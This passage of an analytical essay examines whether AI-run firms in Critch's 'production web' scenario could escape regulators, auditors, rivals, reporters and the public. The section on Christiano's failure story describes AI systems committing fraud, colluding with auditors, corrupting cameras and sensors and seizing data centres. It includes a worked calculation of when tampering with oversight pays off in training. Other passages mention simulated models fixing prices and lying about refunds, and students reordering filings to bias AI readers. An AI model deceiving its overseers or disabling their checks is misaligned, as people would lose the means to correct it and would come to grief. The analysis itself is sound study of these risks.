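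Publishers outside the EU also have to comply if people in the EU use the AI system's output. That could apply to a site like Acutus if it had European readers, but Acutus had stopped publishing in April and its articles were almost entirely for Americans.

The duty has two exceptions. The first covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The second, which matters more for news, applies where the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label an AI draft that its editor has checked. The exception is sensible, since readers already have someone to hold responsible, and labels would soon mean little if they appeared on every article a chatbot had helped to write.

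An AI-run firm could try to use the same exception. A company is a legal person, so the firm could hold editorial responsibility. It would still need a human review, but the Act does not specify how long the review must take or how much the reviewer must understand. At Acutus, someone pressed a button a few seconds after the last correction. A regulator could reasonably refuse to call that a review, but it would be much harder to challenge a firm that hired one person to spend five minutes on each article. The firm's lawyers might also argue that "human" applies only to the review, so software could exercise editorial control, though that seems to go against the purpose of the rule.

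A label would also do little about the builder's problem. She would learn that AI had written the stories about the kiln, but not that a competing cement company had chosen them, which is what she needed to know. The cement company could avoid the label by having a person write the articles while its software picked the subjects and dates.

Another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, comes closer. It has applied in full since August 2025 and requires media companies to publish the names of owners who can influence how they operate. Readers who know the owner can allow for its interests. Landymore notes that OpenAI bought a technology talk show in spring 2026, and anyone who follows the programme can find that out. The anonymous sites in version 1d would be breaking this law from their first day, but to enforce it, an authority would first have to discover who ran them.

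## How regulators, boards and auditors lose track

Even when overseers know who runs a company, they depend on records to learn what it is doing. Auditors read accounts, boards read what management sends them, and regulators read filings. These records may be missing, they may be too fast or complicated to follow, or the company may have chosen what to include and how to word it. Only the last of these is controlling communication, since a company that keeps no records or works too fast for its auditors may not care what they think. Critch's slow stories depend mostly on missing records and speed.

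### Records that nobody makes

In version 1a, auditors lose track of the companies' payments when the companies give up human currencies for digital ones. How much auditors could still see depends on the kind of digital currency, which Critch does not specify. Anyone can download Bitcoin's ledger of every payment, but it lacks the names and purposes that banks collect because the law makes them check who their customers are. An auditor would see that one account had paid another, but not that the payment was for cement. If the companies kept a private ledger among themselves, an auditor would not see the payments at all.

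Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, point out that changes to American law in 2012 let big private firms stay out of public reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They want Congress to reverse those changes. Unless it does, an AI-run firm that never sold shares to the public might never have to publish an annual report.

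Companies may also publish less when machines are reading. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. Firms more exposed to AI processing cut back on voluntary disclosure afterwards. The proposed explanation is that chatbots sometimes invent facts, which makes a company's silence harder to notice. Readers who worry about such errors also give a company less credit for what it does disclose. Investors processed information faster after the launch, but the study found no evidence that the information's overall quality had improved. This is a borderline case, since deliberately leaving something out is one way to shape a record.

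### Records too fast to follow

Critch and Russell use the 2010 flash crash as an example of diffuse responsibility. It is the best-documented case of officials who had an enormous record of an event and could not quickly explain it.

On 6 May 2010, American shares were already falling on bad news about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., the market fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A few securities briefly sold for one cent. The share and futures markets had both crashed, so the SEC, which oversees shares, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now).

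The CFTC and SEC published a preliminary report twelve days later (SEC, 2010). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC had by then analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. Even so, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) offered only working hypotheses. For example, the New York Stock Exchange slows trading when a share moves too sharply, and staff could not yet tell whether this had calmed the market or made matters worse by sending orders to other exchanges. They also wrote that trading took place in microseconds while the collection of data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

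The final report appeared on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It focused on a fund manager who had sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in roughly 20 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explained that the fund's algorithm sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began to resell them. Because the resales counted as volume, they would have made the algorithm sell faster.

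The preliminary report had already described a trader who sold from about 2:32 to about 2:51, even as prices recovered. So the agencies had much of the answer in their data within twelve days, but spent months working out what it meant. If an AI-run firm changed its purchasing method every week, an investigation of that length would explain a method that was 21 versions out of date.

The explanation changed again nearly five years later, in April 2015, when the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 criminal counts. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had placed about $200 million worth of orders that he planned to cancel, and his software had changed or replaced them 19,000 times. The CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. People still dispute how much of the crash this explains. But his orders created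 a false record, which other traders' programs would have treated as a sign that many people wanted to sell. Officials who cannot yet follow a record may not be able to tell whether someone has tampered with it.

The crash is also evidence that overseers can stop something they do not understand. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that handles these futures paused trading for five seconds, and prices then rebounded. Exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices. All of this happened before anybody knew the cause. A five-second pause does a stock market little harm, but a pause in the production web could leave people without food or electricity, so the companies' speed is most dangerous once people depend on them.

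A system can be too complex to audit even when speed is not a problem. In another of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, a technology company automatically tests small changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to drive growth by making users cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. One employee gets an outside non-profit to audit the company. The auditors cannot make sense of the testing system, which no law requires to be intelligible, and they find no fault. The company could then presumably advertise that it had passed an independent audit.

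### Filings written for machines

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied American companies' SEC filings to find out whether companies write differently when they expect software to read their reports. They estimated machine readership by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in large batches. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

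The researchers then scored how easily software could process each filing, for instance whether it could recognise tables. When a company's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies typically differ), its filing scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on this measure. Other downloads had no meaningful connection with the score. This kind of adaptation is harmless and probably helps everyone.

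Changes in word choice are more worrying. Software had long judged a text's tone by counting words that a general Harvard dictionary classed as positive or negative. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for financial documents, which became a standard tool for algorithms. The publication date let Cao and colleagues test whether companies were writing for the algorithms. Those that were would start avoiding the new lists' negative words only after 2011, and would have no new reason to avoid the Harvard ones. Companies with many machine readers changed their wording in this way. Until 2010 they had followed the same trend as companies with few machine readers, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the two groups explains the change.

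The effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report. The study also cannot show that any investor lost money because a company wrote "challenge" instead of "loss", since the figures in the accounts could be the same.

The 2022 draft of the paper adds a second test, based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT judges a sentence by its context and not by a list of words. After its release, negative tone as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose investors had more AI expertise. So companies seem to have adapted to BERT even though they couldn't look up its scoring in a dictionary. They could still learn by trial how it scored text, and the paper mentions reports of investor relations departments that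 run draft disclosures through algorithms before publishing. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that might lead trading programs to sell its shares.

Cao and colleagues also found that companies that would soon need to raise money cut more negative words, while those at greater risk of lawsuits cut fewer. If fear of a lawsuit restrains companies today, they would have less reason for restraint in Critch's production web story, where courts find it hard to identify any harm.

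### When the reader is a chatbot

Language models can read a whole annual report at once, so a company can no longer rely on the report's length to hide bad news. But the order of the text can still change some models' answers. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes an exercise that Bradford Levy, who researches AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago, gives his students. They try to get a more favourable answer from an AI model about a company's report by moving sections and paragraphs around, without rewriting anything. This works on some models because they give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

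Bloomberg Government also reported that some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives would rather not highlight. It named none of them, and the classroom exercise shows that the trick is possible but not how common it is. Companies already used similar tricks on human readers. A working study by Scott Asay, described in Tippie College of Business' *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* (2025), found that firms use bullet points, tables and bold type in earnings announcements to draw attention to good news and away from bad.

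Attempts to measure how much companies now write for language models are at an early stage. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a study of 80 management discussions, the part of an annual report where executives explain the results, from 20 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini scored each one from 0 to 5 for signs that it was written for machine readers, such as structured formatting, repeated keywords and an impersonal tone. A high score is weak evidence of intent, because a cautious lawyer would write much the same text for a human reader. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* describes a loop in which AI writes in AI-friendly language for AI to interpret, but the study it reports covered only four companies.

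Some adaptation makes the answers better. According to USTP's *Study*, researchers in Austria and Germany worked with the consulting agency nexxar to analyse more than 2,500 ChatGPT prompts and answers about 20 listed companies. Euro Security's *Study* (2026) reported that annual reports published as web pages appeared in the answers three times as often as PDFs and led to more accurate statements. A company that chose web pages for that reason would influence what people learn about it, and those people would benefit.

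A regulator with the same tools would face the same problem as these investors. Suppose an SEC examiner asks a model to summarise 500 annual reports and flag the ten most worrying. A company whose report gets a mild summary does not have to deceive her, because she will never open the report. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) explains that a capable model can find a named item in a long filing almost without error, yet the item need not affect the model's overall judgement. She could ask where the report mentions a lawsuit, get the right page, and wrongly conclude that the lawsuit had affected the ranking.

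Board members may be easier to mislead, because the management software would write the papers they read and a busy director might ask another model to summarise them. *Reading Is Not Using* cites an experiment in which an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information advantage more than it improved their judgement. A director who relied on such summaries might stop being "concerned and overwhelmed" without understanding any more than before.

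### Christiano's story

In these studies, company managers know what they would like to play down. In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), records become worthless even though people work hard to keep them accurate. "Outer alignment" is the problem of giving an AI system a training goal that matches what people want. In this story, the systems are trained, roughly, to make things look good to the people checking.

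It begins much like the production web. AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites, and automated finance systems invest based on audits by other AI systems. At first the people in charge understand what is happening. Then the factory designs and investment arguments become too complicated for them to judge, so they rely on results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities survive in war games.

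Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent fourth quarter with no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after learning that they can corrupt communications from the city to make everything look fine.

When a fraud comes to light, people respond sensibly. The developers penalize the systems heavily in training, replace false audit figures with the corrected ones, and audit the auditors. Cameras and email records would reveal any threat to an auditor, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others still work. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious, even a year later.

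A fraud that nobody discovers brings no penalty. Suppose a fraud earns a system 10 points in training and discovery loses it 100. Fraud then raises its expected score only if the chance of discovery is below 10%, and more auditors and cameras can push the chance well above that. But if the system can corrupt the auditors and cameras by giving up 3 points, fraud raises its expected score again once this brings the chance below 7%. Each new safeguard makes tampering harder, but a system that defeats all of them still gets the reward.

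Christiano describes how people gradually lose the ability to notice what is happening. Chief executives mostly decide which jobs to hand to AI, and they can talk as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. When untraceable drones threaten cities, governments build a system of cameras and bookkeeping that makes somebody answerable for every attack. The system works, but nobody can explain how, and automated regulators and police maintain it together with the automated companies they are supposed to watch.

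For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, watchdogs trained to find frightening stories always find one. People can no longer tell real dangers from invented ones, and they become numb to the warnings. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in terms a person would understand. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of robots and parts whose purpose they cannot work out. They cannot tell whether the factory makes "widgets or weapons" without asking another AI system.

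Finally, the machines corrupt the sensors and communications, destroy some of the equipment and seize the data centres. They permanently replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of this appears in any report, and the machines' own measurements show perfect results.

In this scenario, the distortion of the record grows out of its complexity. People stop understanding the factories long before anything corrupts the reports, so they rely on the reports more heavily. The executives' talking points mislead the executives at least as much as their audience, so they are not a publicity campaign.

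Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He assumed that alignment would be somewhat harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected, and he considered the story's outcome worse than the one he expected. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if the change took decades instead of about three years, because people would have time to solve the problems. Models in Andon Labs' simulations fixed prices and lied about refunds, which is some real evidence for the early frauds. There is much less evidence for the ending, which requires the systems to predict very accurately what every inspector would notice.

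### Better records

Critch and Russell propose that companies produce auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. They suggest that heavy use of computing could be enough to trigger oversight. They quote 2023 Senate testimony by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, very large training runs and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

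Reports on chips are a good answer to missing records. A company can leave the banking system, but its chips still need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, all of which an inspector can find. The reports would show how many chips a company has better than what it uses them for. Two firms might each declare 2,000 chips when one uses them to plan lorry routes and the other to write letters to legislators. Communications reports could help distinguish the two firms if the reports listed whom the software contacted. But these reports would also contain a lot of private correspondence, and Critch and Russell do not say how much of it an auditor should see.

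Regulators would not detect a closed loop of trade from single firms' reports, because each company's purchases would look normal. Critch and Russell therefore want one or more institutions that can view how computing and communications systems interact worldwide. These institutions would also check whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. The flash crash supports the idea, because one of the first questions for investigators was whether selling in futures had spread to shares, and the law had divided oversight of those markets between two agencies.

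The response to the crash also suggests that the work would be slow. In 2012 the SEC ordered a single record of trading across the American stock and options markets, and firms began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash. That record covered one industry in one country, with identifiable firms and a regulator that could fine them. A worldwide version would need countries to cooperate while some of them compete to attract the same companies. Critch and Russell leave open whether the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body should receive the information.

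They also want companies to use AI whose decisions people can understand, because more data would not help an institution that cannot interpret it. They cite Cynthia Rudin and a colleague, who argued in 2019 that such AI may perform almost as well. If so, companies could use it without falling behind, and one of the pressures in Critch's story would be weaker than he assumes. But that research came before the large language models that now manage Andon Labs' shops, and developers can still explain only part of what happens inside those models.

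Shaped records are the hardest to fix this way, because the company's own software would write the reports. Strauss and colleagues found that around two-thirds of more than 7,800 company filings about AI were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. They propose a separate item for AI incidents on the form that American companies use to announce major events. A fixed question leaves less room for clever wording and rearranged paragraphs than open-ended text, but the company would still decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

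Overseers are better protected when someone other than the organisation they oversee takes the measurements. A power company, for example, can measure a data centre's electricity use without relying on what the data centre reports. The tobacco treaty's ban on industry-run tracking applies the same principle. In Christiano's story, this protection fails once machines also build and maintain the sensors, so a regulator would want to keep some meters that people install, read and occasionally replace without notice.

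American policy is moving towards shorter company filings. According to Bloomberg Government, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering cutting what companies must disclose about executive pay and risks. SEC officials argue that long reports overwhelm investors and that the cost of writing them discourages companies from going public. The second argument has some weight, because companies that stay private disclose far less. But Levy thinks AI has made the length of reports increasingly irrelevant, and that the SEC should study how managers try to bias the models that read them. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder group As You Sow, complained that the agency was trying to suppress information just when people had the means to handle more of it.

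## Would rivals, reporters or the public expose the problem?

People can find out what a company is doing without seeing its records. Competitors may know and may gain by telling. Reporters look for this kind of story, and the public may turn against the companies without waiting for proof. In the slow versions of the production web, the truth comes out too late for anyone to act on it. For the scenario to happen, the evidence has to stay hidden for years or fail to convince people when it comes out.

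### When competition brings out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that the facts will emerge if people with a stake in a decision compete to influence it. In its model, the parties can hide facts but cannot invent them, because the decision maker can verify whatever they present.

Under those rules, she may not need competition, provided she is sceptical and knows what to ask. Suppose a regulator knows that a factory has measured its pollution on a scale from 1 (clean) to 4 (filthy). If the factory publishes nothing, she assumes a 4. Any factory with a 1, 2 or 3 therefore does better by publishing, so only the filthiest stay silent and she learns the truth about all of them. But she has to know that the measurement exists and which result the factory would rather hide. If she has never heard of the pollutant,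 she learns nothing from the factory's silence.

Competition between informants can make up for a decision-maker's ignorance if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because someone then gains by correcting any false belief she holds. Where interests are less opposed, Milgrom and Roberts found that she needs both competing informants and a good deal of suspicion.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) examines how much competing persuaders would choose to find out. They start out knowing no more than anyone else and decide which tests to run, and everyone sees the results. Each persuader can add to what the others have revealed but cannot take anything away. More competition therefore tends to produce more information, and if some persuaders have directly opposed interests, they may reveal everything.

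The journal version, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), is more cautious and calls the effect of competition ambiguous in general. Competing persuaders are sure to reveal at least as much as a cartel would only if each of them alone can add any further information to what the others have revealed. Firms in the production web might not meet this condition, because each sees only its own purchases, and damage that thousands of firms cause together may show only when somebody combines their records.

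Even where the condition holds and competing firms reveal as much as a cartel would, they may reveal nothing. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the automated economy is dangerous, and will demand strict regulation if their estimate rises above 50%. Every firm would lose from regulation. However many firms compete, none will run a test, because the best result would leave it no better off and the worst would lead to strict regulation.

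If people already thought there was a 60% chance that the economy was dangerous, regulation would be on its way and the firms would have a reason to run tests. The best test for the firms would prove the danger one time in five and otherwise lower people's estimate to 50%, just low enough to avoid regulation. The average estimate would still be 60%, as it must be. Out of 100 cases, the economy would be dangerous in 60, and the test would expose the danger in 20 of those. Since all the firms want the same result, none would pay for a better test.

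If an environmental group that wants regulation can also run tests, testing continues until everybody knows the answer. Whenever the firms have brought people's estimate down to 50%, more evidence can only help the group, so it keeps testing. In this example, one determined opponent brings out more information than any number of rival firms with a shared interest.

Rival firms tell customers a lot about their products. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), firms compete for a customer by revealing how good their own offers are. Each reveals more as the number of firms grows, and with an unlimited number each would reveal everything. This kind of competition can help customers learn whose cement is strongest, but it does not help expose damage that every cement maker causes, because a customer who learned of it would have no better firm to switch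 to.

### Exposing a rival

Suppose an AI-run firm has evidence that a competitor is draining a town's groundwater. Publishing it would win the firm contracts worth $2 million, but the scandal might lead the government to regulate the whole industry, which would cost the firm $5 million. If the probability of regulation is *p*, the firm's expected gain from publishing is 2 − 5*p* million dollars, so it publishes only if *p* is below 0.4.

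How likely a firm is to publish evidence against a competitor depends largely on whether the problem is the competitor's alone. If the competitor drilled one illegal well, people will blame the competitor, and the firm can publish safely. If every firm in the industry pumps too much water because their software learned the same habits, anyone who investigates the competitor will soon look at the others, so the firm will keep quiet. Competition would then produce plenty of reports about individual culprits but very few about the problem they share, which is what kills people in Critch's story. Readers could easily take those reports as a sign that the system was working.

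Small scandals can add up, though. Suppose ten firms each publish one story that has a 10% chance of leading to regulation. Each story is worth the risk to the firm that publishes it, but the chance that at least one leads to regulation is about 65%. Each firm ignores the risk its story creates for the others, much as a member of a price-fixing cartel ignores the other members' losses when it secretly cuts its price.

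Software that bargains well might solve this problem by agreeing to keep quiet. It's hard to guess whether the agreement would last. In Andon Labs' simulations, one model usually formed cartels and a later one kept breaking its truces.

The DAOs of version 1d also have a reason to stay silent because they all benefit when the public thinks well of DAOs. If exposing another DAO also cost the exposer $1 million in lost goodwill, it would speak only if the probability of regulation was below 0.2. But a DAO with a recognisable name might gain goodwill by showing that it did not have the same problem.

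Regulation should also become less likely as the companies become harder to stop. Once governments can't regulate them, the companies no longer have this reason to protect one another, which fits the late discovery in Critch's story. But by then they might not gain much from telling people either, since most of their customers would be other companies.

Companies outside the web have the best reason to expose the problem. The automated steelmaker's old suppliers, who lose its business because their sales staff take days to reply, would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down. They also know the industry and can afford lawyers. There are many such companies early in the story, but each later closes or automates, and those that automate also have something to lose from regulation. Exposure is therefore most likely early on, when the harm is smallest.

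### Planted stories and real ones

Like the environmental group, a reporter gains from a scandal and loses nothing if regulation follows. The Midas Project exposed Acutus about four months after the site went online, but the site's open database helped, and a more careful firm would have secured it.

Reporters also need people to believe them. *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) models two parties with opposite interests who secretly pay to control individual news items. Readers know this happens but cannot tell which items are affected or who is behind them. In the model, readers become sceptical of the most striking stories on both sides, because those are the ones a secret sponsor would choose to publish. The two sides' efforts do not cancel out, because readers discount the stories that would have taught them the most if they had been honest.

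A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an honest newspaper prints an alarming story about an industry 50% of the time if the industry is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. A reader who initially sees a 20% chance of danger should raise that to 71% after seeing the story. Now suppose campaigners secretly control 30% of stories and make them all alarming, while the industry controls another 30% and makes them all reassuring. Alarming stories will appear 50% of the time if the industry is dangerous and 32% of the time if it is safe. The same story should now raise the reader's estimate only to 28%.

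If the campaigners were the only ones planting stories, her estimate would have reached 33%. The industry's reassuring stories leave fewer honest ones, so an alarming story becomes weaker evidence. An AI-run firm could plant stories of every kind, including wild accusations against itself, until people stopped learning much from the news. It would not need to make them believe its own version of events.

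The same model gives some reason for hope, because its readers have good reason to prefer news sources that share their views, where criticism of their own side is believable. Someone who admires automated companies would learn little from an attack in an environmental magazine, but a lot from a business newspaper that had turned against them. A few outlets that usually support such companies, and whose owners readers could identify, might do more to expose the production web than many hostile ones.

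### Would honest advisers spoil the scheme?

Paul Christiano, whose own failure story begins much like the production web, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He could not see why the shareholders do so badly. A company whose software did what its owners wanted could automate just as fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, then use the proceeds as its owners wished. So competition explains why firms produce a great deal, but not why the output would go to anyone other than their shareholders.

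Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not simply tell the board what was happening. The companies were heading for a catastrophe for their owners, so the AI should have wanted the board's help in avoiding it.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. The number 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it becomes practically zero. In his picture, the AI chief executive follows instructions, including the board's instruction to stop checking in. It may even warn the board that its decisions will drift further from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes its rivals would stop doing the same, but the boards never reach a deal. Critch therefore blames failed bargaining between companies more than failures in their software.

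Christiano disagreed. He answered that software which keeps a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people costs too little to put a company at a serious disadvantage. He estimated that an investor who saves 95% of her income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, she would lose less than a third of her share, which strengthens his argument.

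Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he expected companies that care only about growth to pull ahead quickly in the early years. He described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that prefers efficiency forms inside one of them, comes to dominate public discussion and makes its host richer, so the other culture copies it. The change is too subtle for the leaders to call a meeting about it, and the subculture has an incentive to persuade outsiders that it will not take over. This is the only point in the exchange where control over what people hear helps explain the outcome, but the persuaders are humans, and their software does what they ask.

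Christiano and Critch also disagreed about whether automated firms would cooperate, which affects what would happen in the groundwater example. Christiano pointed out that the firms in the story succeed by maximising their own profits, so they should not pass up profit to help each other. On that view, a firm with evidence against a competitor will usually publish it when it expects to gain. Critch thought that firms with fast, creative negotiating software could reach deals that benefit both sides, in which case they may well agree to keep the evidence quiet.

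Christiano's objection could also apply to the people companies try to influence. Suppose every citizen has an AI adviser as faithful to her as the loyal chief executive in his objection is to its board. When the builder reads a third bad story about her cement supplier, her adviser could point out that nobody knows who owns the site publishing it and that the site has never printed anything good about the supplier. It could then look up the inspection records of all the other suppliers. Selective news has much less effect on someone with that kind of help.

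Another commenter made a similar argument about governments. If AI advisers at least don't lie to the leaders who use them, they will warn those leaders that the competition is about to kill everyone, including them. A few large powers could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to spend heavily on safety while staying ahead of smaller countries. The commenter thought that the production web could hardly happen unless AI systems badly failed the people they worked for, in government as well as in business.

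I find that argument strong against a version in which firms are merely good at deceiving people, but it has gaps. The firm that supplies the adviser may itself belong to the web. A few AI companies supply today's most popular chatbots, and strict regulation of AI would cost them money. Even an honest adviser cannot report what was never recorded. And an adviser loyal to a legislator may help her win the next election even when that does not serve the public.

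People may also learn of the problem and carry on anyway. The company boards in Critch's scenario know they are giving up control. In the same comments, he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to the bottom this century, losing control of their technology to the point of human extinction. The other commenter conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably would not.

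### Would the public stay quiet?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that stories of gradual AI catastrophe leave out organised resistance. He mainly criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, complaining that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse. He says people in these scenarios watch as they lose control of institutions, whereas real people interpret what is happening, form groups and fight back.

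Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data and the Writers Guild of America's strike over AI in Hollywood. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

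He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could change history before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a forecast of disaster can likewise prompt people to prevent it. He calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity".

The production web is less open to this criticism than Jedlička's main targets are. In version 1c, some people do demand a shutdown, but those who depend on the companies stand in the way. Jedlička expects such a group to form and calls its members "AI-loyalists". His historical examples also partly support Critch, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines spread anyway.

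Still, the public did not seem very content in 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Meanwhile, the industry's super PAC was raising tens of millions of dollars for candidates who favour lighter regulation.

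American voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

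These votes matter more than the poll because they can stop construction, and AI-run firms would need many data centres. They also show that people can resist without understanding how the systems inside the buildings work, since they can notice a higher electricity bill without auditing a company.

But the voters were objecting to harm they could see, and in the production web such harm stays small until late in the story. The companies sell cheap goods and pay off their workers, and in 1d they give away houses. A developer turned down by one town can also try the next, as Critch's companies do with countries. The 2026 votes are good evidence that people will not accept visible harm when the benefits go mainly to others, but much weaker evidence of how people would treat companies that had made them rich.

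### How far AI can change people's minds

Companies could also try to persuade the public. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points for those who disagreed at the start. About two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

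The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts and figures. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%, but tailoring arguments to the individual added very little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Nearly 30% of the checkable claims from the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

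The effects were smaller in some real election campaigns. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

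A shift of ten points on such a scale does not mean that ten people in a hundred change their vote. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, and few people would choose to spend ten minutes discussing regulation with a company. An AI-run firm would have an advantage if people already used its assistant every day to order food or plan a journey. If it had halved the price of housing, it could also make a strong case without lying much.

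The firm's opponents could use the same tools. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not rebounded two months later. Since tailoring adds so little, a company with detailed data on its customers may not be much more persuasive than a charity without any. The charity's harder problem is getting people to talk to its chatbot.

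### What today's resistance depends on

A defender of the scenario could reply that people resist effectively in 2026 because companies and governments still need them. The Hollywood writers could strike because studios needed scripts. In the production web, the workers have already left, so nobody can strike, and companies that sell mainly to each other have little to fear from a boycott. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes this loss of leverage as a general threat to democracy. As AI replaces human labour, thought and participation, citizens lose leverage in several areas at once, and governments have less reason to answer to them.

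They also describe how officials could lose the ability to recognise public anger. Suppose an agency checks the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed rule, so that every comment comes from a real person. Officials have usually taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cares a great deal. Once everybody uses AI to write, a letter from someone whose water well has run dry looks the same as one from someone who only pressed a button. Officials could then badly misjudge what people want, even with no fraud.

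The news media are in a similar position. Human reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* had time to trace the emails about gas furnaces to CiviClick because readers, advertisers or wealthy owners paid them. If people's incomes came to depend on the automated companies, so would most of the money for reporting. That is a guess, though. Newspapers can be harshly critical of the industry their town depends on, but one that loses its advertisers has to find someone else to pay its reporters.

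Votes should remain effective for longer than strikes, because pensioners and unemployed people have the same vote as everyone else. The towns that rejected data centres needed courts and police who would enforce the result, not the voters' labour. Former employees with generous retirement packages might have more time to campaign. But voting no would be riskier for them. Voters in 2026 could turn down a data centre and still have power, food and work the next morning, whereas people in the production web would be voting on the companies that supply all their food.

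## Does control of communication cause the loss of control?

People who depend on the production web for food might know exactly what is wrong with it and still vote to keep it running. If so, the firms' publicity, lobbying and news matter much less than they seem to. But if people would act in time once they heard the truth, the firms' control of communication could decide the outcome.

### Four roles and a test

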